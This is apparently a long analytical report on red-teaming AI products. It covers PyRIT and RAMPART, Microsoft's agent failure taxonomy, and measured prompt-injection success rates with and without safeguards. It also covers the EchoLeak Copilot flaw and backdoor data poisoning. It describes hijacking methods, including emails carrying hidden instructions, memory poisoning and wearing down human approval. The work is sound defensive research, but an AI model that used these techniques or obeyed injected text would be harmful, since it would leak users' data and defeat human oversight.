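The paper doesn't report how many flaws the team found at each layer, how serious they were or how the five case studies were chosen. In four of the five, the listed weakness is in the model: three involve poor safety training and one involves gender bias in generated images. Only the video case has a weakness in the surrounding software. This selection is odd for a paper that recommends testing whole systems, but it doesn't show that model flaws are more common than software flaws.

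The cases prove that system-level flaws occur in real AI products. To estimate how often, readers would need a count of weaknesses by layer and severity, and the time the team spent on each layer, since testers find more flaws where they look harder.

The news site DIGIT reports that Microsoft's red team carried out 67 operations in 2024, and Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) counts more than 100 in 2025, but these totals are little evidence of how effective the red teaming was. Feffer and Sinha accept that companies may red-team effectively in private, but warn that presenting the practice as a solution to every risk verges on "security theater". Bullwinkel and colleagues don't present it that way, and their last lesson is that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete.

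### What PyRIT does and what people do

Microsoft's testers began writing scripts to automate their attacks in 2022, and Microsoft (2024) released the resulting software, PyRIT, in February 2024. A tester supplies a goal and some starting prompts. PyRIT can translate or encode the prompts, send them to the target and pass the replies to a scorer, which is often another LLM. In longer attacks, an attacking model uses each reply to write the next message. In a test of one Copilot system, the team generated several thousand prompts for a single type of harm and scored the answers in hours instead of weeks.

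*PyRIT* (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, 2024) describes how people and software divided the red teaming of Microsoft's Phi-3 models before their release. Over six weeks, the team tested for 15 categories of harm. The PyRIT software sent the single prompts, including encoded ones and public jailbreaks, and ran simple conversations that asked for harmful content. People ran the subtler conversations, which led the model towards a harmful answer in small steps. Harmful answers became much less common after several rounds of testing and retraining. The published percentages exaggerate the risk to ordinary users, because the team wrote its prompts to provoke harmful answers.

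People also have to check the scores. Lopez Munoz and colleagues tried PyRIT on Gandalf, a game in which players persuade a chatbot to reveal a password, and it completed the first four of ten levels. But in one published conversation, the chatbot gave the password as "COLOLOCO" instead of "COCOLOCO", and the scorer recorded a success because it checked only that the reply contained a password. According to the 2026 transparency report, Microsoft's researchers have since found significant validity gaps in common red-teaming metrics and in the use of one model to judge another.

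Bullwinkel and colleagues find automated scoring good enough for simple questions, such as whether a reply contains hate speech. They rely on specialists to judge replies about medicine, cybersecurity and weapons. People also judge how a chatbot responds to someone in distress, and whether an answer that is harmless in one culture is offensive in another.

PyRIT can deliver an indirect injection by sending an email or adding text to a web page. The Cloud Security Alliance identified a lack of checks on the system around the model, and RAMPART, a newer tool built on PyRIT, partly addresses this. RAMPART checks which tools an agent uses and what happens as a result, according to Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity*. Security researchers typically use PyRIT on a finished system, while engineers run RAMPART as they build one and can turn each red-team finding into a test that runs after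 every change.

RAMPART can repeat a test and require that an action be safe in a minimum share of runs, which is 80% in Microsoft's example. That threshold would be far too lenient for attack A. An assistant that sent the contract in 20% of runs would pass, but an attacker who sent ten such emails would have a 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89% chance of getting the contract.

### Failures of agents, new and existing

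Microsoft published a list of failure modes for older kinds of AI in 2019, according to its *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025). In April 2025 its red team added a taxonomy for agents, based on interviews with developers, reviews of existing systems and its own tests. *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, classifies 27 failures as either security or safety failures, and as either new or existing. Security failures damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, while safety failures typically harm users or society. New failures occur only in agents, while existing ones also occur in other AI systems but matter more in agents.

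| | Security | Safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New | Agent compromise, injection and impersonation; manipulation of the flow between agents; poisoning of the process that creates agents; multi-agent jailbreaks | Harmful content in messages between agents; unfair priorities among users; loss of an organisation's knowledge; goals put before users' safety |
| Existing | Indirect prompt injection; memory poisoning; knowledge base poisoning; bypass of human approval; compromised tools; incorrect permissions; resource exhaustion; poor isolation; excessive agency; lost data provenance | Poor accountability; unhealthy attachment to an agent; amplified bias; impersonation of users; consent without enough information; hallucinations; misread instructions |

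"Agent injection" means adding a malicious agent to a system, for example to outvote the others, and is distinct from prompt injection. Bryan and colleagues list indirect prompt injection as an existing security failure and consider it potentially the most significant failure for agents. They leave out failures that an agent inherits from its model, so attack B, the contractor's poisoned examples, has no clear place in their list.

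Memory poisoning is also an existing security failure. To demonstrate it, the team built an email assistant on GPT-4o and sent it an email. The email planted an instruction in the assistant's memory to forward messages about the company's code to an outsider. The assistant then forwarded four of ten emails about code. In the other six cases, it had not checked its memory before replying. When the team changed the system prompt to encourage such checks, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time.

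Ten emails are too few to give a precise rate, but the cause of the increase is clear because the model stayed the same. A developer might make the same change just to get better answers. Testing GPT-4o alone could not have revealed the problem, because the memory was part of the application. The attack fits the entry for indirect injection, because of how the instruction arrived, and also the one for memory poisoning, because the instruction was stored in memory.

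### The 2026 revision

After a year of testing deployed agents, Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) announced a second version in June, with seven more failures:

| Added failure | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| Agentic supply chain compromise | An outside component, such as a tool or prompt template, brings in malicious instructions |
| Goal hijacking | Instructions that seem to fit the task redirect the agent's final goal |
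| Inter-agent trust escalation | A compromised agent claims an identity or permissions that nobody verifies |
| Computer use agent visual attack | Content on a screen looks innocent to people but contains instructions for the agent |
| Session context contamination | Something introduced early in a session biases later steps |
| MCP / plugin abuse | An attacker exploits the protocols that connect agents to tools |
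| Capability / architecture disclosure | The agent reveals its tools, its prompt structure or the rules for when it asks permission |

The additions overlap. A malicious tool description, for instance, could be either supply chain compromise or MCP abuse.

Microsoft says tests of the model alone will not reveal trust escalation, session contamination or some ways of bypassing human approval. This is convincing because each depends on several steps or on components other than the model. The evidence on frequency is weaker. Microsoft reports that testers bypassed human approval at "very high frequency" and saw indirect injection and memory poisoning at "high frequency", but gives no counts. It also says the year's work disproved some of its earlier predictions, but does not identify them.

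The finding about approval still matters for the office assistant, because asking the employee to approve emails to new addresses is an obvious defence against attack A. Microsoft's testers got around such checks by sending so many requests that people stopped reading them, by splitting a harmful action into harmless-looking steps, and by exploiting systems in which chance determined whether approval was requested. Microsoft recommends fixed rules for when to ask, and a summary based on the actual tool call instead of the agent's description. The employee would then see the real recipient and the attached contract before the email was sent.

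## What measured attacks show about testing by layer

In its paper, Microsoft argues for attacking whole systems, but it doesn't run the same attacks on a product and on the model inside it. AI developers have since done so for prompt injection, and their published results show that testing a model alone is a poor guide to how well the product will resist attacks with its safeguards in place.

### The same attacks with and without a filter

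The most detailed figures are in Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September 2026. A system card is a developer's report on the tests it ran before releasing a model. The security company Gray Swan supplied an automated attacker called Shade, which had practised on earlier Claude models. Shade made 200 attempts to hijack coding agents in each of 40 scenarios, or 8,000 per model.

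Anthropic reports results with and without its "prompt injection probes". These guardrails check tool outputs, such as files, and flag text that looks like an injected instruction before the model acts on it. The table shows results for a stronger version of Shade, which Gray Swan trained for longer. All four models reasoned before answering.

| Model | Successful attempts without probes | Successful attempts with probes | Scenarios with at least one success, without and with probes |
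| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 36 and 35 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 and 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% | 40 and 39 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 and 40 of 40 |

Sonnet 5 had a wide lead without probes, so a company that looked only at those results would choose it. With the probes on, Fable 5.1 did slightly better. That difference of three percentage points over 40 scenarios may be chance, but the probes clearly removed most of Sonnet 5's lead.

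Testing each layer separately and multiplying the results works only if the model and the filter fail on unrelated attacks. The probes cut the success rate against Opus 5 by 80%. The same reduction would have lowered the rate for Sonnet 5 to about 4%, but it was almost 16%. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps the attacks that fool Sonnet 5 also tend to get past the probes. NIST's taxonomy warns of this kind of shared failure.

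### Two hundred attempts at the same target

A safeguard can look much stronger when measured by the share of attempts that succeed than by the share of scenarios breached. When the original version of Shade attacked Fable 5.1, 9.26% of attempts succeeded without probes and 2.05% with them. At least one attempt succeeded in 31 of the 40 scenarios without probes and in 18 with them.

If attempts were independent, the formula for repeated tries would give this chance of at least one success in a scenario with the probes on:

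1 − (1 − 0.0205)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98

The formula therefore predicts that Shade would breach about 39 of the 40 scenarios, more than twice as many as it did. Without probes, the formula predicts that Shade would breach all 40.

The formula fails because, as in CAISI's repeated attacks, the scenarios aren't equally difficult. Suppose 22 of them were immune to this attacker and each attempt at the other 18 had a 4.6% chance of success. The average over all 40 would still be about 2%, but 200 attempts at each would breach almost exactly those 18. Whenever the chance varies between scenarios, applying the formula to the average predicts too many breaches. Attempts may also resemble one another, so if one fails, the next probably will too. The formula also ignores that an attacker who learns from each failure becomes more likely to succeed.

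The error grows with the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results for an older model on a set of strong attacks from Gray Swan:

| Attempts | Reported success rate | Rate if attempts were independent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The formula is nearly right at ten attempts. By 100, the attacker has probably succeeded against most of the easier targets and is mainly repeating attacks on the harder ones.

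The relevant figure depends on the attacker a company expects. Against the stronger Shade, the probes reduced successful attempts on Fable 5.1 by more than three-quarters but fully protected only two more scenarios out of 38. They would help considerably against a single malicious email but little against an attacker who could try 200 versions unnoticed. Anthropic considers the test deliberately generous to the attacker, because real attackers don't usually know the exact system they face, and repeated attempts make detection more likely.

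An attacker can also send one email to many companies, and the success rate per attempt is then the better measure of the danger. If an injection worked 2% of the time, sending it once to each of 1,000 similar assistants would hijack about 20 of them.

### A safeguard that passed attacks to a weaker model

The figures "without probes" do not quite measure the model alone, because Fable 5.1 also has a filter against cyber misuse. When the filter blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer instead. Anthropic left this fallback on during the tests because customers would encounter it too.

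In the original Shade test, the older model, Opus 4.8, gave 95% of the valid responses. The attack succeeded in 9.77% of those and in none of the 369 from Fable 5.1. With the stronger attacker, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered led to a hijack. The overall success rate was 56.87%, so Shade must have hijacked Opus 4.8 in roughly 89% of the requests that model received.

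These numbers exaggerate the difference between the two models. The filter sent the requests that looked most like cyberattacks to Opus 4.8, and these may have included the most effective injections. If Fable 5.1 had answered them itself, some might have worked.

The result is still the best evidence here for testing an assembled system. Testing only the requests that Fable 5.1 answered would have found no successful attacks, and testing only the misuse filter would have shown whether it recognised dangerous requests but not which model answered them afterwards. The weakness came from how the two components were connected, and each may have worked as intended. Anthropic says it is working on how its filters interact.

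Testing the whole system revealed this problem only when the attacker was strong enough. Gray Swan also ran a fixed benchmark of 1,804 attacks from its public competitions, with the fallback on. One attack succeeded in the 1,653 runs that Opus 4.8 served, and four in the 5,471 that Fable 5.1 served, so the rates were almost identical.

### Different tasks and stronger attackers

Results from one kind of task are also a poor guide to results from another. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a coding test in February 2026, even without safeguards. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

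Those last two percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, and Anthropic's September test of computer use had 14 scenarios. If the February test also had 14, the safeguards prevented successful attacks in three scenarios, too few to estimate their value precisely. The difference between coding and computer use is much larger, and a company that relied on the coding result would have badly misjudged the security of an agent that clicks through web pages.

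By September the pattern had reversed. The original Shade succeeded in more than 9% of attempts when Fable 5.1 was coding, but in only two of 2,800 (0.07%) when the model operated a computer. Adding the probes didn't change the computer-use rate. Testers therefore can't assume that one type of agent is always safer.

For browser agents, Anthropic ran ten attempts in each of 110 test environments. Without safeguards, 2.64% of the 1,100 attempts hijacked Fable 5.1. None succeeded with "auto mode", which adds a second filter to the probes. The probes check incoming content, and the second filter blocks dangerous tool calls before the agent makes them. But the test didn't include Gray Swan's adaptive attacker. Red teamers had developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, and nobody revised them to get past auto mode. Auto mode did well against these attacks, but the result is weaker evidence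 of how it would handle new ones.

In NIST's January 2025 agent hijacking evaluation, new attacks raised the success rate against the same agent from 11% to 81%. Anthropic's coding tests show that a stronger attacker can also change which model looks safer. The original Shade attacker succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5 and 9.26% against Fable 5.1, but the stronger version succeeded much more often against Opus 5 than against Fable 5.1. Its success rate against Sonnet 5 without reasoning was 40.30%, up from 0.15% with the original.

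The individual rates above will soon be out of date, if they aren't already, because Anthropic has since released newer models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, November 2026) reviews the system card for the successors to Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

### Two public competitions

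Public competitions let many people attack many developers' models under the same rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on one in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. More than 62,000 attempts got an agent to break a policy. The table gives average success rates for different kinds of violation:

| What the attacker got the agent to do | Direct injection | Indirect injection |
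| --- | --- | --- |
| Reveal confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Pursue a conflicting objective | 7.0% | Not reported |
| Produce prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Take a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All violations | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Prohibited actions had the lowest success rate when attackers typed their instructions to the agent, and the highest when the instructions arrived in outside material. A team that tested only through the chat window might have ranked prohibited actions as its lowest risk. For the hypothetical office assistant, such a team would put off testing attack A, the email with hidden instructions.

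The comparison isn't controlled, since participants chose their own attacks and some tasks may have been easier to attack indirectly. The percentages also can't be shares of all 1.8 million attempts, because 62,000 successes would be only 3.4% of those, and the paper gives an average of 12.7% for both kinds of injection. The percentages are better for comparing the two routes than for estimating how often one message would succeed.

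The organisers also replayed a set of attacks chosen because they worked. With ten queries, success approached 100% against most models, including two that hadn't been in the competition. Some attacks therefore transfer from one model to another, but these results are weak evidence of how often an average attempt succeeds.

The 2026 competition, which CAISI has also described, focused on indirect injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports results from 41 scenarios in which agents called tools, wrote code or operated a computer. Attackers had to manipulate an agent without its user noticing. Of the 272,000 attempts, 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded, and the success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

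The competitions had different tasks, models and rules, and they seem to have counted attempts differently, so the fall in the rate for indirect injection from 27.1% to 3.2% does not show that agents became eight times safer. The choice of attacks also affects the rate considerably. Opus 4.5's rate was 0.5% in the competition, where weak attempts counted too, but 4.7% for a single attempt in the benchmark of strong attacks.

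Attacks don't always transfer between models, either. Dziemian and colleagues released 95 attacks that worked on the open model Qwen but on none of the closed models in the competition. A tester who practises on an open model because it is cheap will collect some attacks that fail against the real target, and will probably miss others that work only there.

Gray Swan's fixed benchmark for Fable 5.1 uses attacks from competitions like these, selected because they worked on several models. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 9.2% of the time against the best model from another developer. Most of the other models were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic leaves out models that took part in the competitions, since attacks written for a particular model make it look worse than its rivals. But Anthropic kept its own misuse filters on and isn't certain what safeguards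 the other developers had, so the benchmark compares models together with any safeguards that were running.

### A few hundred poisoned documents

Prompt injection tests start with an attack and measure how often it works. A backdoor is harder to test for because the tester usually doesn't know the trigger.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how much poisoned text an attacker would need in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute collaborated on the study. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker controls some percentage of the training data. If an attack's success depended on that percentage, larger models would be harder to poison, because they learn from more text.

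To check this, the researchers trained models of several sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed poisoned documents into training sets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size, even though they made up a far smaller share of the largest dataset, which was more than 40 times the size of the smallest.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which the contractor uses to attack the office assistant in attack B. These results suggest that the company shouldn't count on thousands of good examples to dilute a few dozen bad ones.

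The experiments have limits. The pattern may not continue in models much larger than 13 billion parameters, as some commercial models probably are. In the main experiments, the trigger made the model write gibberish, which is simpler than writing a believable report that finance has approved a payment.

The study also measured how easily an attacker can plant a backdoor, but not how easy it is to detect. Searching for the trigger by querying the finished model is unpromising. If the trigger is any sequence of three words from a list of 10,000, there are 10¹² possibilities, and a tester sending 1,000 prompts a second would need about 32 years to try them all.

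Testers could shorten the search by correctly guessing that the contractor's trigger is a project name. The company could then run every project name in its records through the assistant in an afternoon. But the testers would also have to put the names in emails that ask for a summary, and notice that the payment approval was false. Comparing the fine-tuning examples with the finance department's records might be quicker and wouldn't require guessing the trigger.

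### Where each weakness can be found

The measurements support a rough division of the work:

| Weakness | Where to test | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model tends to follow instructions in outside text | The model, with hostile text supplied as a document or tool result | Success rates differ widely between models under the same attacks |
| The model and a guardrail fail on the same attacks, or a guardrail passes requests to a weaker model | The assembled product | Anthropic's results with and without probes, and with its fallback |
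| Memory or tool settings make an attack more damaging | The assembled product | Microsoft's email assistant, where only the system prompt changed |
| The server runs outdated software | The infrastructure | Microsoft's video case; the injection studies didn't test for this |
| The model has a backdoor with an unknown trigger | The training data and the supplier, before the model is finished | The small number of documents needed, and the number of possible triggers |

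Testing the model alone is worthwhile, even though it can't predict the result for the product. It takes few resources to repeat, and it shows how much the company depends on its other controls. A perfect result for the assembled product can hide that dependence, as in OWASP's image link example.

### What nobody has measured

No published controlled experiment appears to compare layered red teaming with red teaming of a single layer. The closest evidence among these sources is a chart that Anthropic published for its Chrome extension. It shows results for four models, each tested without added safeguards, with the original safeguards, and with improved ones. This separates the benefit of a better model from that of better safeguards. But the chart compares defences against only one automated attacker, and it doesn't show whether a team finds more flaws by dividing its time between layers.

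Developers are also difficult to compare. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 covered prompt injection only through connectors, which link a model to outside services, and used attacks that OpenAI already knew. It gave a robustness score, where higher is better, while Anthropic gives an attack success rate. Anthropic's figures are more detailed but describe its own products. Its injection results also omit how often the probes flag harmless material, so a filter that stopped every attack would score perfectly even if it blocked half of an employee's email.

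Researchers could test layered red teaming directly by building several copies of one product and planting known flaws in each: a model that obeys hidden text, a mail tool with no limits, an old software library and a backdoor. Teams of equal skill would then spend equal hours attacking the model alone, the finished product, or each layer in turn, and the researchers would count the flaws each team found, weighted by severity. The result would depend heavily on which flaws the researchers planted. To choose a realistic mix, they would need to know how often real products have flaws at each layer. Microsoft's red team has tested more than 100 products but hasn't published how many had flaws at each layer.

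## The same attacks and layers under each framework

To count how often real products fail at each layer, testers would have to give the same flaw the same name and assign it to the same layer. The published frameworks make this difficult. This table classifies the three attacks on the hypothetical office assistant under six of them:

| Framework | Sorts by | Attack A: hidden text in an email | Attack B: a contractor's poisoned examples | Attack C: a malformed file and an old library |
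| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIST taxonomy (2025) | Attacker's goal | NISTAML.015 Indirect Prompt Injection; NISTAML.039 Compromising Connected Resources | NISTAML.023 Backdoor Poisoning | Out of scope |
| MITRE ATLAS | Step in the attack | AML.T0051.001 Indirect Prompt Injection; AML.T0085 Data from AI Services; AML.T0086 Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | AML.T0010.002 Supply Chain Compromise: Data; AML.T0020 Training Data Poisoning | AML.T0049 Exploit Public-Facing Application |
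| OWASP Top 10 (2026) | Rank | LLM01 Prompt Injection; LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure; LLM03 Excessive Agency | LLM05 Data and Model Poisoning | LLM04 Supply Chain |
| Cisco | Attacker's objective, with codes for harmful content | AITech-1.2 Indirect Prompt Injection; AISubtech-8.2.3 Data Exfiltration via Agent Tooling; AISubtech-15.1.24 Confidential Data | AITech-6.1 Training Data Poisoning; AISubtech-9.2.2 Backdoors and Trojans | No exact match; nearest is AITech-9.3 Dependency / Plugin Compromise |
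| OWASP Red Teaming Guide | Part of the system under test | All four phases | Model phase in the overview; system and runtime phases in the checklists | System phase |
| OWASP AI Exchange | Place of entry | Input threat: indirect prompt injection | Development-time threat: data poisoning | Generic runtime security threat |

The frameworks base their labels on different features of an attack. Suppose the hidden text in attack A told the assistant to misstate the contract's price instead of sending it out. NIST sorts by goal, so its second code would change to NISTAML.027 (Misaligned Outputs). ATLAS records steps, so its list would no longer include the exfiltration technique. The AI Exchange's label would stay the same, because the text would still arrive as input.

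OWASP numbers its codes by rank, so the code for the same attack can change between editions. Cisco's third code for attack A depends on what leaked. If the stolen file held customers' personal details instead of a contract, the code would become AISubtech-15.1.25, and no other label in that column would change.

The AI Exchange's label for attack B depends on where the attacker gets in. If an intruder had replaced the weights on the live server instead, the label would change to runtime model poisoning, but the attack would still be LLM05 in OWASP's Top 10. In the Red Teaming Guide, the label depends on which part the team is testing, so attack B appears in three phases.

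The frameworks differ on whether attack C is in scope. NIST leaves it out, so a test report based on NIST's index would have no row for the old library.

A tester who records the attacker's goal, the entry point, each step and what leaked can work out all of these codes later, but can't recover those facts from a single code.

### EchoLeak, a real version of attack A

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security's Aim Labs found a flaw much like attack A in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their email and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains that an outsider could send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked about company business, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and leak confidential details through an image link, as in the example from OWASP's Red Teaming Guide.

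Copilot couldn't send email itself, so the attack had to get past several safeguards on this indirect route. The 2023 categories below are Reddy and Gujral's. The 2026 categories and the phases are inferred from OWASP's descriptions.

| What failed | OWASP 2023 category | Nearest 2026 category | Red-teaming phase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A filter for injected instructions missed the email | LLM01 Prompt Injection | LLM01 Prompt Injection | Implementation |
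| Copilot combined a stranger's email with internal files | LLM08 Excessive Agency | LLM03 Excessive Agency | Implementation |
| A filter for outside links missed one way of writing them | LLM02 Insecure Output Handling | LLM10 Improper Output Handling | Implementation |
| The chat window loaded images automatically | LLM06 Sensitive Information Disclosure | LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure | System |
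| An approved Microsoft service forwarded the request to the attacker | LLM02 and LLM06 | LLM10 and LLM02 | System |
| The answer did not mention the email, so the employee had no warning | LLM09 Overreliance | LLM07 Misinformation | Runtime |

No row belongs to the model phase, although the attack worked only because the model followed an outsider's instructions. Reddy and Gujral's list of failed defences does not include the model, because nobody had relied on it as a defence.

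Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and customers didn't have to do anything. Reddy and Gujral describe changes to the application and mention no retraining of the model. Copilot now removes certain links and images from outside content, and companies can reportedly stop it from using outside messages in some contexts.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers. EchoLeak therefore shows that attack A can work against a widely used product, but not that criminals have used it. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known prompt injection to cause concrete data theft in a production system. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a similar Copilot flaw from February 2024, but exploiting it required the victim to click a link.

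Official severity scores for EchoLeak also differ. Microsoft rated it 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (GCVE, 2025). They disagree mainly on "scope", a setting for whether a flaw in one component harms something outside that component's authority. Only Microsoft judged that EchoLeak did this. Changing that setting alone would raise the lower score to 8.6. The rest of the gap comes from Microsoft's view that the flaw also slightly affected integrity.

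The right place for a fix depends on the product. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes ShadowLeak, a related flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. The provider's servers, not the employee's browser, sent the request that carried the stolen data, so limits on images in the chat window would not have stopped it. A company that monitored only its own computers might not have detected it.

### Three views of what prompt injection is

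The best argument for treating prompt injection as a weakness of the model is that changing only the model can make the same application much safer or more dangerous, as the measured attacks show. A November 2026 record in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* describes a flaw in Kiro, Amazon's coding tool, that could let an outsider run commands in a customer's online workspace. The record ties the risk to agents running particular models, such as DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3-coder-next.

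If the weakness is in the model, its developer must train it to ignore instructions in outside text, and customers must test again whenever they change models. But a company that uses another company's model usually can't wait for the supplier to retrain it. Amazon, for example, made none of the models named in the record and dealt with the Kiro flaw itself.

Another view is that the application is at fault. In November 2024, MITRE added prompt injection to its Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of the kinds of mistake that make software and hardware vulnerable. The entry, *CWE-1427*, attributes the problem to the way a product builds its prompts, which leaves the model unable to distinguish a user's input from the developer's instructions.

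This view is useful because each flaw has an owner who can repair it. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* includes a flaw that GitLab, a platform for software projects, fixed in October 2026. A logged-in user could insert text into an AI agent's instructions and cause commands to run under other people's names. GCVE also lists a flaw in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, where a crafted prompt could switch off the step in which a person approves a command. Users had to install a new version. The software should never have let a model skip the approval step, even if better training might make a model less likely to do so.

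On this view, the application's developer must do the testing as well as the repair. MITRE recommends running each test several times and repeating the tests whenever the model or its weights change.

However, MITRE is too optimistic in rating input sanitisation as highly effective. It works in MITRE's first example, where a chatbot compares two catalogue entries, because the developer can reject anything that isn't a catalogue number. No such rule would work for the office assistant, because a genuine email can contain almost any sentence. David C, of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns against trying to block known attack phrases, since attackers can reword them endlessly.

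MITRE also notes that indirect injection and jailbreaks may have a different root cause and need a different entry, so Attack A might not belong under CWE-1427. Microsoft filed EchoLeak under CWE-74, a much broader entry for all kinds of injection. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists CWE-77, command injection. A search for CWE-1427 would miss both records. This gives some support to the suspicion that OWASP's incident count missed injections filed under other names.

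David C argues for a third view, that prompt injection is a lasting property of LLMs which designers have to contain. He calls an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into acting for someone who has fewer permissions than it does. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but not an LLM, because it receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's in the same stream of tokens.

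The system's designers must then limit the damage with fixed rules outside the model. David C recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its permissions drop to that person's level. After reading a stranger's email, the office assistant could do only what the stranger could do, so it couldn't open contracts. Testers would assume that an attacker controls the model, make the worst requests they can think of, and check that the other software blocks them. David C says an LLM may be the wrong tool if the remaining risk is too high.

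*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) cites a related idea from the software developer Simon Willison, the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The office assistant has all three, as did Copilot. Removing any one of them would prevent this kind of theft, but it would not prevent a false summary.

Containment is the safest basis for planning. A company that trusts its model or filter too early could lose the contract, while restricting the assistant sacrifices some convenience, even if models eventually learn to ignore injected instructions. The inconvenience may be considerable, because an assistant that can't open company files after reading outside mail can't answer a customer's question about an order. David C says it is "very possible" that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection, but his argument concerns current LLMs and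 doesn't prove that the problem is permanent.

Companies should still choose resistant models and fix mistakes like the one in Strands. David C points out that SQL injection attacks continued after the 1990s and peaked around 2010 because few websites had applied the known remedy. Prompt injection has no equivalent remedy yet, so the decisions developers make now about permissions may matter for a long time.

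### Parts of the system with no agreed layer

OWASP and NIST also divide systems differently. Some placements in this table are inferred, because the publications don't mention every part by name:

| Part | Red Teaming Guide phase | AI Testing Guide group | NIST AI 600-1 scope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained model | Model | Model | Model or system |
| System prompt and guardrails | Implementation | Application | Model or system, or application |
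| Fine-tuning data | Model, system or runtime | Data, model or infrastructure | Model or system |
| Retrieved documents | Implementation | Application for injected instructions; data for leaks | Application |
| Tools | Implementation, system or runtime | Application or infrastructure | Application |
| Servers and software libraries | System | Infrastructure | Model or system, if anywhere |
| Human users | Runtime | No group of their own | Application |
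| Many organisations relying on one model | None | None | Ecosystem |

The schemes classify the trained model the same way and servers in largely the same way. NIST's scopes describe how far a risk extends, so they fit individual components only loosely.

Retrieved documents are hard to classify because they can cause two different problems. An attacker can plant a document that affects the model through the prompt, or faulty search permissions can expose a confidential document to the wrong employee.

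A tool includes a description that the model reads, application rules that determine when the model may use it, and code that may run on a remote server. "We tested the tools" could refer to any of these.

People can be victims, safeguards or unwitting helpers in an attack. The employee in attack A does nothing wrong by asking for a summary, but might also approve outgoing messages. A team using the AI Testing Guide's groups could easily leave out that approval step because it isn't a software component.

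A company that hires outside testers should therefore list the components it wants tested, because testers could read "the application layer" as either including or excluding the mail tool.

Some researchers avoid the problem by giving each threat several labels. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) describes each threat as T = ⟨S, B, P, A⟩, where S is the affected surfaces, B the trust boundaries involved, P the security properties violated and A the system designs in which researchers have examined it. Each element can have more than one value, so for attack A, S could include both the incoming mail and the mail tool. The notation omits the order of events by design, so a tester would still need something like ATLAS to show which step a defence could interrupt.

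Guilherme Junior's *GenAI Security Crosswalk* classifies layers by their role in an incident: where the attack started, how it spread, where it did harm, and where detection failed. EchoLeak, for example, might start in the incoming email, spread through Copilot's document search, and do harm in the chat window, with the injection filter failing to detect it. This is more useful than choosing a single layer because it identifies several places to add a control.

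### What crosswalks and coverage studies found

A crosswalk matches the categories of one framework to those of another. Guilherme Junior's project covered 41 risks and 20 frameworks. The version OWASP released in September, *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), maps 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that OWASP also matched the 2026 Top 10 to nine outside frameworks and taxonomies.

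These mappings save a compliance team a great deal of reading, but they start from OWASP's lists and match each entry to the outside controls that address it. They can therefore reveal gaps in other frameworks much more easily than gaps in OWASP's own lists. A web tool for the earlier version also gives companies a coverage score, which at the lowest level depends only on the boxes they tick. Companies can support a score with test results, without which it is weak evidence of security.

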